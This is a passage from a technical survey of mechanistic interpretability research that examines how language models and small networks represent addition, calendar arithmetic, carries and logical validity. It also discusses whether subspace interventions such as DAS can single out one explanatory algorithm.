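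The other measure, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how an output score responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. A Pizza uses only the average of the two embeddings, so moving either point has the same effect, and the cosine similarity of the two gradients is 1. In an ideal Clock with a single frequency, the effect of moving a's point depends on b's position. Differentiating gives a similarity of cos w(a − b), which averages zero over all pairs.

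The same reasoning helps classify Nanda and colleagues' network. If its projections had included the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, cos w(a + b) alone would have explained 8/π², or about 81%, of their variance. The measured figure was 93% to 98%, which is closer to what a Clock would produce.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, in earlier studies, one-layer perceptrons used about p/2 frequencies and one-layer transformers used far fewer. Circular features do not require attention. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how they emerge in a two-layer perceptron from random starting weights.

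### Learning to add k from examples

A pretrained language model may have to infer a number from examples before adding it. In the prompt "5 → 8, 12 → 15, 40 →", that number is 3. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B tasks of this kind with many different numbers to add. They used an optimisation method to trace the ability to just three attention heads.

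The information these heads extract from the examples lies in a six-dimensional subspace. Four dimensions track the units digit of k, and the other two track its overall size. The units digit repeats every ten numbers, so its code is periodic, and the size dimensions distinguish 3 from 13. If this division is right, swapping only the activations along the units dimensions between a prompt for k = 23 and one for k = 47 should make the model add 27 on the first prompt.

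Hu and colleagues also found that the later examples in a prompt suppress mistakes from earlier ones, so the heads do more than average a separate estimate from each example. The six dimensions describe the number to be added, but not how the model combines it with the new input, 40.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and then converting 14 to February. It doesn't use the Clock, which would turn the circle of months halfway round, even though Engels and colleagues had found that language models represent months and weekdays on circles.

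The model's errors suggest that it doesn't add months by rotating around a circle. With offsets of up to 24 months, it was always right when the month number and the offset added up to 12 or less, but right only 55% of the time when the sum was larger. Rotation would make passing December no harder than any other step. The circle's location is also evidence against rotation. Probes found a circle at the month's own token, but the model combines the month with the offset at the last token. No reliable circle appeared there until layers 22 to 25, although the result was already present after layer 18.

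Feucht and colleagues located the variables with DAS, training a separate subspace for every task and variable. The inputs were easiest to exchange just before the MLP in layer 18, and the output just after it:

| Task | IIA, starting value | IIA, offset | IIA, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

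If all four tasks share one mechanism, the low figures for addition need an explanation. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model has already "fused" the two numbers more closely in an ordinary sum. The model may store a month and an offset along different directions because they are different kinds of word, but in "36 + 62 =" both inputs are plain numbers. If the model adds their codes along the same directions, as in the Pizza algorithm, no subspace contains the first number alone.

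The comparison is also uneven. The researchers tuned the DAS training settings on the weekday input at this same place in the network, then used them for every task. The model answers about 70 of the 98 weekday prompts correctly, so training and test pairs inevitably share prompts. Addition has 10,000 prompts and far more possible answers, but DAS had the same 3,584 training pairs and at most 16 dimensions. More data or more dimensions might raise the 61.7%, and the scores alone don't show how much of the gap is due to fusion.

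The table also does not distinguish rotation from ordinary addition, because both algorithms have a starting value, an offset and an output. To separate them, the researchers copied the layer 18 state from a month prompt into an unrelated sum, using the combined output subspaces of both tasks. With "six months after August" as the source, the model tended to answer 14. Two month prompts with the answer March, one with a sum of 3 and one with a sum of 15, produced different numbers. If the model had rotated around a circle of twelve months, both prompts would be expected to produce the same number.

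This intervention produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. For month prompts that the model normally gets wrong, it produced the right sum 63% of the time. In those cases, the model could add but failed to convert the sum into a month. In the opposite direction, patching 6 + 8 into a month prompt made the model answer February. This worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without patching.

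### How layer 18 encodes a sum

The model still uses circles, but their periods suit decimal numbers rather than calendars. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums to predict cos(2πs/T) and sin(2πs/T), where s is the sum and T is the period, or the number of steps in a full turn. The best periods were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same probes found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 when applied to month, weekday and hour prompts.

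The researchers used these probe directions to change the sum. "Four months after March" gives 7, so replacing the code for 7 with the code for 6 should make the model answer June. This worked well on average for all four tasks, but only after they made the new signal ten times as large as the original. Results also varied by prompt, and the method largely failed for "three months after January". Such a large change may take the state outside its natural range, so the exchanges between tasks are better evidence that the model uses the sum.

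Most of the calculation in that MLP depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Feucht and colleagues selected them because their output weights overlap with the DAS subspace for the result of a sum. They then either set these neurons to zero or kept them and set all the other neurons in the MLP to zero:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 neurons | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months, offsets 1–12 | 81% | 78% | 37% |
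| Weekdays, offsets 1–7 | 92% | 90% | 41% |
| Hours, offsets 1–24 | 93% | 81% | 51% |
| Addition, numbers 1–100 | 95% | 86% | 24% |

Each of these neurons multiplies two quantities that it reads from the residual stream. On the hours task, for 17 of the 28 neurons, one quantity depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the offset. These neurons can therefore supply products like those in the angle-sum identities. The neurons form groups by period, and each group writes to its own circle. For four hours after 18:00, the combined output of the period-5 group points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

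The weekday results fit this account less neatly, despite having the highest IIA. When the researchers patched weekday prompts into sums, the results only made sense if Monday counted as 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0. They chose both numberings after seeing how the model behaved and say they do not understand how it numbers the days. The 28 neurons clearly matter for weekdays, but the evidence that the model calculates a particular decimal sum is much stronger for months and hours. How the model gets from 14 to February is also unknown.

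### A helix or a bag of heuristics

Before this study, two accounts of ordinary addition in language models seemed to conflict. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that models represent numbers on a helix and add them with a form of the Clock algorithm. A helix combines a circle with a straight line. A number's position on the circle gives a remainder, such as its last digit, and its position along the line gives its approximate size. The full code uses several circles with different periods, so it has more dimensions than an ordinary helix.

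Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued instead in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models rely on a "bag of heuristics". In their account, a neuron responds to a simple pattern in the input, such as a number in a certain range, and raises the scores of the answers that fit it. For the prompt "36 + 62 =", one neuron might raise the scores of answers from 90 to 110, another those of even answers, and a third those of answers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 98 and 108 satisfy all three. As with the partial rules for the three-digit sum, no part of the model has to compute the whole sum.

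Part of their evidence is a circuit in Llama-3-8B with all the MLPs but only six attention heads, which reproduced the model's behaviour on addition with a score of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90. These results show that the model needs few heads to bring the numbers together, which is consistent with both accounts.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) extended the heuristics account to attention. The researchers split the attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B into smaller units and plotted when each unit was active for every pair of numbers in a 100 × 100 grid. Individual arithmetic units seemed to fetch numbers according to several unrelated rules. The plots show when a unit is active, but its effect also depends on what it writes and which other units write with it.

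The 28 neurons suggest that the two accounts partly describe the same thing at different scales. Among them are two parity neurons, one of which responds when two even numbers give an even result. Together, the two neurons supply the period-2 component of the sum, although the response of that one neuron looks like a heuristic on its own. Disabling both shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. Rules about even answers and remainders after division by 5 correspond to the circles with periods 2 and 5.

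The accounts still disagree about how these parts work together. An unordered collection of rules would not necessarily form a code that works outside the task where the model learned it. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the groups of neurons write to separate circles, and later layers can use the combined result as a number or convert it to a month. This favours a structured code for the sum, but it does not confirm that the model uses the Clock at every step, because the model may produce the neurons' activity with a mixture of products, thresholds and special cases.

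Behavioural failures are another reason the heuristics account persists. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) cites tests in which models that were good at standard addition did badly with unfamiliar symbols or gave different answers to a + b and b + a. These failures rule out a fully general procedure for the whole task, but they are compatible with a regular addition mechanism that receives poor input because the model cannot translate the unfamiliar symbols into its usual number code.

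### Digits and carries

The school method of addition handles each digit separately and carries between columns. In Yan's probes of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, carries became readable from about layer 14 and almost perfectly so by layer 19. Probes for the sum also reached nearly 100% accuracy at layer 19, while probes for the separate digits reached it only at about layer 28. Yan interprets this order as a progression from core computation to a more abstract representation of the result. But if the model needed the carries to compute the sum, they should become readable clearly before it, and they do not.

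The sum probes' task was also easier than their name suggests, because each had to distinguish just ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the last digit. The digit probes had to recognise a digit in sums of any size, and a later study by the same author suggests why this could be harder.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, studied three-digit sums in the base Llama-3-8B model. Its vocabulary has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it produces such a sum in one step. When the whole state at the last token was replaced with the state from another prompt, the model never gave the other prompt's answer if the swap was made at layer 16 or earlier, and always did if it was made at layer 17 or later. Turning off attention in layers 18 to 32 left accuracy at 99.9% or more on problems the model normally solves. Turning it off in layer 17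 as well reduced accuracy to about zero. So after layer 17, the last position contains all the information the model needs to produce the answer.

Yan could then edit individual digits. Turning 423 into 453 means subtracting the direction for a tens digit of 2 and adding the one for 5. Both directions are differences of class means, calculated from sums with the same hundreds digit. Directions from sums with a different hundreds digit mostly failed. They worked after a rotation within a small shared subspace, but random rotations and rotations fitted to the wrong context did not help.

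The rotation is weaker causal evidence than it may seem, because Yan fitted it to the directions of the same context in which it was then used. The close fit shows that the directions for the ten digits keep nearly the same angles to one another when the hundreds digit changes. Because the directions rotate, no fixed direction represents "tens digit 5", which may be why probes for a digit in any context succeeded so late. These edits act on a sum that the model has already largely computed, so they provide little evidence about whether it used carries or circles to compute it.

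Carries are harder to avoid when a model writes long answers one digit at a time from the left, because each digit can depend on a carry from columns the model hasn't written yet. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) investigates this in Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers. It proposes that the model estimates a continuous *carry potential* and then rounds it down.

For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. Adding it to the hundreds digits, which add up to 5, gives 6, the first digit of 651. If the model's estimate is slightly noisy, the carry here would still be 1, but in a sum with a carry potential of 0.99, the estimate could easily become 1.01 and add a false carry.

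In two-dimensional plots of the final layer, the states clustered by output digit and, within each cluster, by carry. Most errors lay between clusters. The carry potential changed gradually along a path of states with the same column sum. Wen and colleagues report that errors also became more common near whole-number values of the potential, as would be expected if the model rounds a noisy estimate.

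The school method is also hardest to carry out when the carry potential is close to a whole number, because the carry then depends on digits far to the right. A model that used this method but stopped passing carries after a few columns would fail on many of the same problems. However, if it simply ignored distant columns, it would only miss carries, and Qwen3-4B also added false ones. This favours a noisy estimate, though a carry procedure that sometimes guessed could also make both kinds of error.

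The plots show that the carry potential is represented in the final layer, where the model has practically chosen its digit. An interchange in an earlier layer would better test whether the model uses the potential. If it does, replacing a potential of 1.1 with 1.9 should leave the digit unchanged but more vulnerable to noise, while replacing it with 2.1 should raise the digit by one. If the model instead stores a finished whole-number carry, replacing 1.1 with 1.9 should make no difference.

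## Subspaces that preserve or remove logical reasoning

Kean and Boix-Adsera look for the fewest directions in the residual stream that still allow a language model to judge a logical argument. They call the space spanned by these directions a *minimal viable subspace* (MVS). Unlike researchers who study addition, who look for known quantities such as carries and remainders, they name no variables in advance. They then remove the directions to see whether the model loses this ability and keeps its others. They suggest that the MVS reveals a "core machinery for logic" like the network for formal reasoning that Kean and others had reported in the human brain.

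### Searching for the smallest sufficient subspace

The search fixes a layer and a number of dimensions k, then trains the columns of P so that retention changes the model's answers as little as possible. The loss is

L(P) = average over prompts x of KL(p(· | x) ‖ p_P(· | x)),

where p is the intact model's distribution over the next token at the end of the prompt and p_P is its distribution under retention. KL divergence measures how far the second distribution is from the first, and is zero when they are identical. Because the target is the model's own output, the search needs no correct answers and no candidate algorithm.

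Kean and Boix-Adsera repeat this for different values of k at 15 depths in each model to find the smallest k that preserves accuracy. For the ablation, they reuse the same P without further training. This strengthens the design because P was not optimized to harm performance when removed.

The smallest k found is only an upper bound, since training can miss a solution with a smaller k. In Qwen3-8B, one coordinate of the residual stream accounts for 99.98% of the variance from layer 6 onwards, and between layers 6 and 14 the search stalled at a loss near 0.69. This is the loss a model gets by giving both answers equal probability when the intact model is certain of one. The researchers then fixed two coordinates inside the subspace and trained only the remaining directions. At layer 6, this cut the loss from about 0.67 to 0.0034 with the same total number of dimensions.

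### One-step arguments

Each test item has a rule, a second premise and a conclusion, and the model answers 1 if the argument is valid and 2 if it is not. With the rule "If the desk is cool, then it is pink", the four basic forms are:

| Form | Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The desk is cool | The desk is pink | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | The desk is not cool | The desk is not pink | No |
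| Affirming the consequent | The desk is pink | The desk is cool | No |
| Modus tollens | The desk is not pink | The desk is not cool | Yes |

Each form also has a version with a negated rule ("then it is not pink"), making eight forms. Kean and Boix-Adsera combined these with 14 phrasings, 48 sets of content, and two vocabularies (real words and nonwords). They dropped 32 awkward items, leaving 10,720. They trained the subspaces on real words in 11 of the phrasings and tested them on new content, the other three phrasings (one of them about sets and subsets), and nonwords.

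Validity depends on which part of the rule the second premise concerns and whether it affirms or denies that part. Neither fact alone predicts validity. The argument is valid if the premise affirms the first part or denies the second. A linear probe cannot compute validity from the two facts if they are stored separately, so if it decodes validity, the network has probably already combined them.

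However, the kind of second premise always determines the kind of conclusion, so a model can answer every item correctly without checking whether the conclusion follows.

The clearest results came from a two-dimensional subspace at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and a one-dimensional subspace at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-4-12B. Averaged over the two models, accuracy on the three test sets was 97% to 99% before any intervention. It stayed between 96% and 99% when only the subspace was kept (retention), and fell to 50% or 51% when the subspace was removed (ablation). Ablation had little effect on the control tasks, which included general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, remembering words from a list, naming the ink colour of a colour word, and one-digit multiplication. Retention reduced accuracy on these tasks to chance or below. The models' predictions on ordinary text also changed little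 under ablation and a great deal under retention.

### A verdict or a procedure

The one or two dimensions could carry a valid-or-invalid label that the model has computed elsewhere. They would then pass both the retention and the ablation test without taking part in the reasoning, much as cutting the optic nerve abolishes sight and spares hearing even though the nerve doesn't recognise faces.

The choice of layers makes this plausible. In Qwen, probes decoded validity almost perfectly by layer 21, just before the layer with the selective subspace. The models also needed fewer dimensions at later layers. Early layers have to pass on enough information about the argument for later layers to determine whether it is valid, whereas the result fits in one dimension. In a plot of Qwen's two dimensions, a straight line separates valid from invalid arguments.

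The control tasks are weaker evidence for a specialised mechanism than they first appear. Keeping only two of 4,096 dimensions discards nearly all the model's information about a multiplication problem, so failure on that task is unsurprising. Removing two dimensions would usually do little harm to performance on an unrelated task. A subspace trained to preserve the answers to some other yes-or-no question might be just as selective for that question. Kean and Boix-Adsera propose mapping other tasks this way but have not done so. They also report no results for random or PCA subspaces of equal rank. Random subspaces would probably fail at such low ranks, so PCA would be the more useful comparison.

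Other details fit less well with a single stored verdict. Retention applies at every token, so later layers receive one or two numbers for each token. Those numbers could include separate facts about the premises that later layers still have to combine. In Gemma, probes didn't decode validity almost perfectly until layer 24, three layers after the chosen subspace. A plot of a two-dimensional subspace for Gemma also shows arguments clustered by logical form, which a verdict alone would not produce. However, the ablation and retention results for Gemma come from a one-dimensional subspace, so the second dimension in the plot may be unnecessary.

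The subspace might instead carry the instruction to write "1" or "2", and at the last layer tested in Qwen it apparently does. Ablating it there reduced accuracy to zero on two-option MMLU questions labelled 1 and 2, but did not affect the same questions labelled A and B. Gemma showed a smaller contrast, with some loss in both formats. At layer 22, however, ablating Qwen's subspace had little effect on MMLU even with the labels 1 and 2, so at that depth the subspace does not generally control the choice between the two digits. This control does not show whether the subspace holds a verdict or the procedure for reaching it. It also does not fully separate validity from the planned response, because 1 always meant valid in the logic task.

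Multi-step deduction should be the best test of a general mechanism for logic. Kean and Boix-Adsera used a version of PrOntoQA, a benchmark with invented categories. The model reads statements such as "All cumps are plints" in random order and decides whether a named individual belongs to some category, which takes up to three steps. Retention and ablation both affected performance. If the subspace contained everything needed for logic, retention should have left performance intact. The damage from ablation suggests some overlap with the one-step task, but the overlap could be a shared representation of "true" or "valid". The researchers write that they will return to this result in their discussion, but they don't mention it there.

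In an earlier version of the task, a model could answer every question by checking whether the queried word appeared in the premises. Qwen scored 99.8% on that version and 73.6% on the corrected one, so its score can fall only about 24 points before reaching chance. MMLU could also test logical reasoning, because the researchers' version includes formal logic, logical fallacies and the exam-based benchmark LogiQA. But the overall MMLU score averages these with 56 other sources, so it could stay high even if ablation damaged performance on all three.

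The discussion acknowledges that the search does not identify the variables. It suggests comparing the subspaces with ones that DAS has aligned to known logical variables, which would begin to address the question of procedure.

### Swapping two valid arguments

A suitable experiment would use the two facts that determine validity. Suppose the base is a modus ponens argument, and the experimenter replaces the contents of the subspace with those from an argument of another form. If the rest of the model uses only the two facts, or a verdict computed from them, the predicted answers are:

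| What the subspace carries | Source: modus tollens | Source: denying the antecedent | Source: affirming the consequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which part of the rule the premise concerns | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |
| Whether the premise affirms or denies | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| Both facts | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| The verdict | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |

The last two rows are identical, so swapping the whole subspace can't distinguish them. The experimenter would have to swap smaller parts, one direction or one token at a time, between modus ponens and modus tollens, which are both valid. If the subspace carries the two facts separately, swapping only one should make the model answer "invalid". If it carries only the verdict, its contents are the same for both arguments, and no partial swap should change the answer.

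If layer 22 contains only a verdict, the model could still follow a procedure whose steps come earlier. The experimenter could look for a layer where the two facts are decodable but validity is not, learn a subspace for each fact, and use one subspace to change its fact. Both the answer and the projection onto the later verdict subspace should then change as the table predicts. Unlike ablation or retention, this result would connect an earlier variable to a later one.

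To test whether the subspace encodes validity or the planned response, the experimenter could reverse the labels, so that 2 means valid. The experimenter would then give the model an invalid argument with reversed labels and replace the subspace contents with those from a valid argument with the usual labels. The correct response to both original prompts is 1. After the replacement, the model should switch to 2 if the subspace encodes validity, but still answer 1 if it encodes the response.

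### Proofs in words and in symbols

In *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, Fang, Thai and Lei (2026) start from pairs of texts instead of answers. Each pair contains the same proof in English and in symbols. For example, "Mip is a flurp. All flurps are red. So Mip is red" becomes flurp(Mip), a formula for the rule, and red(Mip). They run the model on both versions and average the residual stream over the proof's tokens, which gives two vectors per proof. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then finds one direction for the English vectors and one for the symbolic vectors, such that the components along them correlate as strongly as possible across proofs, and repeats this for further pairs of directions. The subspace is the span of the first 32 English directions.

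Fang and colleagues do not remove the subspace or keep it alone. They amplify it while the model writes out its reasoning:

h′ = h + λ · ‖h‖ · PPᵀh / ‖PPᵀh‖

This adds a vector that points along the projection and has λ times the length of the whole state. The layer and λ were chosen for each model and benchmark using separate development questions. Accuracy was 1.6 to 11 points higher than with ordinary step-by-step answers in all 20 combinations of five models and four logic tests. With Llama-3.1-8B on PrOntoQA, it rose from 70.6% to 75.4%. Random directions gave no consistent gain there, and a negative λ sharply reduced accuracy.

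Steering with the subspace that Fang and colleagues learned from PrOntoQA proofs also improved accuracy on LogiQA 2.0, a benchmark based on Chinese civil service exams, after they adjusted only λ. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 51.8% to 56.2% on one format and from 48.8% to 51.8% on another, or by 22 and 15 questions out of 500. Steering didn't help on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where accuracy went from 65.2% to 65.0%.

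Whether it strengthens logical inference is less certain. CCA finds anything that varies between proofs but is the same in both versions of a proof. That includes names, categories and, in the published examples, a final line stating the answer. Tokens for names and categories had the largest share of their state in the subspace, above negations and quantifiers. The correlation was also high in early layers, before the model could have followed a long proof. A better test would give the symbolic version different names and categories and drop the answer line, so that little besides the logical structure matched.

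Some of the gains may come from shorter answers. Fang and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model had not finished after 1,024 tokens. On PrOntoQA, steering shortened the previously incorrect chains by almost ten steps on average, and they describe one case in which the unsteered model kept repeating itself. Helping a model stop in time would raise accuracy without improving its logic. This could also explain part of the transfer to LogiQA, where the same token limit applied. Comparing accuracy on only the questions that the model finished both with and without steering would show how much of the gain remains.

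### Concepts inferred from examples

Two other studies of 2026 look for subspaces that form when a model infers a task from examples in its prompt, as in the addition of an unstated number. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples of a relation, such as country and capital, followed by a new item. They then made a corrupted version in which the examples no longer fit one relation. At layer 30, they copied parts of the final token's state from the intact prompt to the corrupted one:

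| What they copied | Dimensions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% |
| Learned subspace | 73 | 60.5% |
| Everything else | 4,023 | 40.0% |
| Whole state | 4,096 | 65.5% |

The intact prompt gave 66.0%, so the subspace recovered 78.8% of the loss. The researchers also swapped states between prompts about the same item but different relations. The model followed the new relation 58.8% of the time with the learned subspace, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% for one learned from unrelated relations. The second control is more demanding because its directions carry information about some task.

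The controls are strong evidence that these directions matter, but they don't show that the directions carry the relation. Tang and colleagues found the directions by relating the model's states at the second-to-last layer to the output vectors of the correct answers, so the subspace may contain the answer instead. Both prompts in an exchange concern the same item, so transferring the answer would produce the same result as transferring the relation. Prompts about different items would distinguish the two. For example, if the source prompt asks for the language of France and the base prompt asks for the capital of Japan, the model should output "Japanese" if the subspace carries the relation and "French" if it carries the answer.

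A further experiment suggests that the part of the signal outside the subspace also matters. Tang and colleagues took the change produced by the examples and added either the part inside the subspace or the part outside it to a prompt with no examples. With 12 examples, the outside part gave 58% accuracy, compared with about 66% for the inside part and 75% for the full prompt. They therefore describe the subspace as the main carrier of the task signal and do not claim to have recovered the whole circuit.

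In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify a subspace that appears earlier in the network. Their main task is a reverse dictionary, in which the model sees examples of descriptions paired with words, then reads "Earth's natural satellite" and should answer "moon". They used a version of CCA for more than two sets of vectors to find a subspace shared by the last-token states across the middle and late layers of Llama-3.1 70B. When they corrupted the descriptions in the examples, copying only this subspace from the intact prompt at about layer 40 recovered 91% of the lost log-probability. Random subspaces of the same size recovered far less.

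That baseline is easy to beat because the method tends to select directions along which the states vary a lot. Comparing against the same number of leading principal components would be fairer, and would show whether it matters that the directions persist across layers.

Their transfer experiment is a stricter test of the subspace. They took the difference between the states for two concepts under one set of examples, applied a rotation fitted on other concepts, and added the result to the state for the first concept under another set. The model's preference moved towards the second concept almost as strongly as when both states came from the same set. The concepts therefore keep similar relations to one another in different contexts, and those relations affect the model's answer.

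The ablation results are more mixed. Keeping only the subspace preserved performance in most layers, but removing it reduced the log-probability of the right word by little more than 1 even at the worst layers, which leaves the word about a third as probable as before if the logarithms are natural. The reduction was smaller when the prompt contained more examples. Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining performance to redundancy, so the subspace is nearly sufficient here but not strictly necessary. They do not explain how the model turns the subspace's contents into the right word.

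### What a bottleneck says about an algorithm

The logic subspaces of Kean and Boix-Adsera pass both the retention and ablation tests. The later layers can produce the answer when only the subspace is retained, which leaves one or two numbers per token, but not when it is ablated. The information needed for these judgements therefore passes through a bottleneck at that layer. The subspaces are also selective, since the control tasks do not depend on the same directions.

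A bottleneck restricts the possible algorithms by limiting what each part of the network can do. Qwen does not need the full text of the argument after layer 22, so any step that requires it must come earlier. Measuring the smallest sufficient rank at every layer shows roughly when the model can discard information, although each rank is only an upper bound.

Many procedures are consistent with the same timing. A model could determine the two facts about the second premise and combine them, compare the argument with a stored list of the eight forms, or derive the conclusion and check it against the one given. Each procedure could write the same verdict to the same two dimensions at layer 22. Whichever of the three a model used, ablating those dimensions would then reduce it to chance, and retaining them would preserve its answers.

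## When several algorithms fit the same evidence

A model could judge an argument in any of the three ways just described and still pass both of Kean and Boix-Adsera's tests. Interchange interventions can eliminate more candidates, as they did for the sum of three numbers, but they may still leave more than one. Statisticians call a model's parameters *identifiable* if the data can single out one set of values. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, extend the term to explanations of neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if no other meets the agreed criteria.

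An explanation has to specify an algorithm and where in the network it runs. A network may pass the tests for several algorithms, and the same algorithm may fit several subspaces. For example, Makelov and colleagues' toy network copies a number, and an experimenter could change that number by patching along either of two directions.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a small network to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it is small enough to test every sub-network. They found 85 sub-networks, or circuits, that compute XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 readings each, for a total of about 45,500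 explanations.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from a formula for XOR and looking for groups of neurons whose swaps always had the effect that the formula predicted (an IIA of 100%). They tried only two formulas on this network, and both fitted, in a total of 159 ways.

A second network, trained on the same task, has a circuit small enough to work through, with neurons p and q in the first hidden layer and r and s in the second. In two of the circuit's 24 readings, p is 0 only if both inputs are 1, and q is 1 only if both inputs are 0. Neuron r stands for "p implies q", and s for "p or q".

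| Inputs | p | q | r | s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The readings differ only in the last step, where the output is "not r" in one and "s and not r" in the other. Both are correct in every row, and they would disagree only if r and s were both 0, which no input produces.

An experimenter could force r and s to both be 0 by running the network on 1 and 1 and replacing only r with its value on 0 and 1. The output should then be 1 if the network computes "not r" and 0 if it computes "s and not r", so the result would rule out one reading. But no input produces this state, so a defender of the rejected reading could reply that it still describes every ordinary run correctly.

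Interventions do rule out some candidate algorithms. Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth on this second network, and only four fitted. The test was also weak, because two binary inputs give only 16 pairs of base and source, and four of those pairs replace a state with itself. The 159 alignments do not represent 159 different algorithms, because the researchers count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they place the same algorithm.

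Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from formulas. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network then had less spare capacity. A language model has far more neurons but also uses them to do far more, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

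The researchers also tested a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, although those layers were again only three neurons wide.

Someone who only wants to predict and control a model may not mind if several explanations all work. For someone who wants to know what the model does, preferring the simplest explanation is an obvious but weak way to choose among them. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it needs one more node.

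### A map that fits any algorithm

Most of the methods in earlier sections rotate the residual stream and then exchange some of the rotated coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the rotation R becomes an arbitrary invertible function φ. The altered state is then

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base) + Π[φ(h_source) − φ(h_base)]),

where Π keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero. If φ is a rotation, this is the usual subspace swap. If φ can be any invertible function, Sutter and colleagues prove that some φ gives a perfect IIA for any algorithm that solves the task, under five assumptions:

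- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has states that lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

These are mild conditions. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second one, if we ignore rounding.

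The three-digit sum shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a network looks up its answers in a table with 1,000 rows and never adds anything. Each input has its own state, so the state determines the input. φ can therefore map a + b to one coordinate and everything else about the input to the others. For the base (2, 3, 4) and the source (6, 1, 5), the swap produces the combination "a + b is 7, everything else as in (2, 3, 4)". No input produces this combination, so we can choose φ⁻¹ to map it to a state right next to the one for (2, 5, 4), from which the network answers 11.

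The algorithm that computes a + b first predicts that answer, so the network passes. With a different φ, the same network would answer 8 and pass as an implementation of the algorithm that computes b + c first. φ does the additions, and the network supplies only distinguishable states and a way of reaching each answer.

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. To test whether training could find one, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as φ. On hierarchical equality, rotations gave a much lower IIA in a small network's third layer than in its earlier ones, which looks like evidence of where the network does the computation. With the nonlinear maps, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. The most complex maps reached over 80% IIA even before the network had been trained.

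The same thing happened with language models on the indirect object identification task. The candidate algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Of the Pythia models tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. In the largest model, accuracy began to improve only around training step 3,000, while the IIA of an eight-layer map was near perfect from the start. The IIA of rotations followed the model's accuracy much more closely.

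One candidate algorithm for the equality task copies the first object into a variable and computes the answer from it. The theorem covers this algorithm too, but no learned map for it got much above 50%, which is chance. On the indirect object task, IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, apparently because the maps had learned something about particular names.

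### What justifies a linear map

The natural reply is to forbid maps like these and go back to rotations, which have much less room to store answers. Choosing a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional stream requires setting k(d − k) numbers. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, that is 4,095 numbers for one direction, but over a million for a 300-dimensional subspace. Limited capacity is therefore a good argument for small subspaces and a weaker one for large ones. It also isn't evidence of how the model encodes the variable.

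The architecture also gives a reason to expect linear encoding, because modules read the stream through a matrix and can access a linearly encoded variable in one step. But they apply nonlinear functions right after that step, so they can use other codes too.

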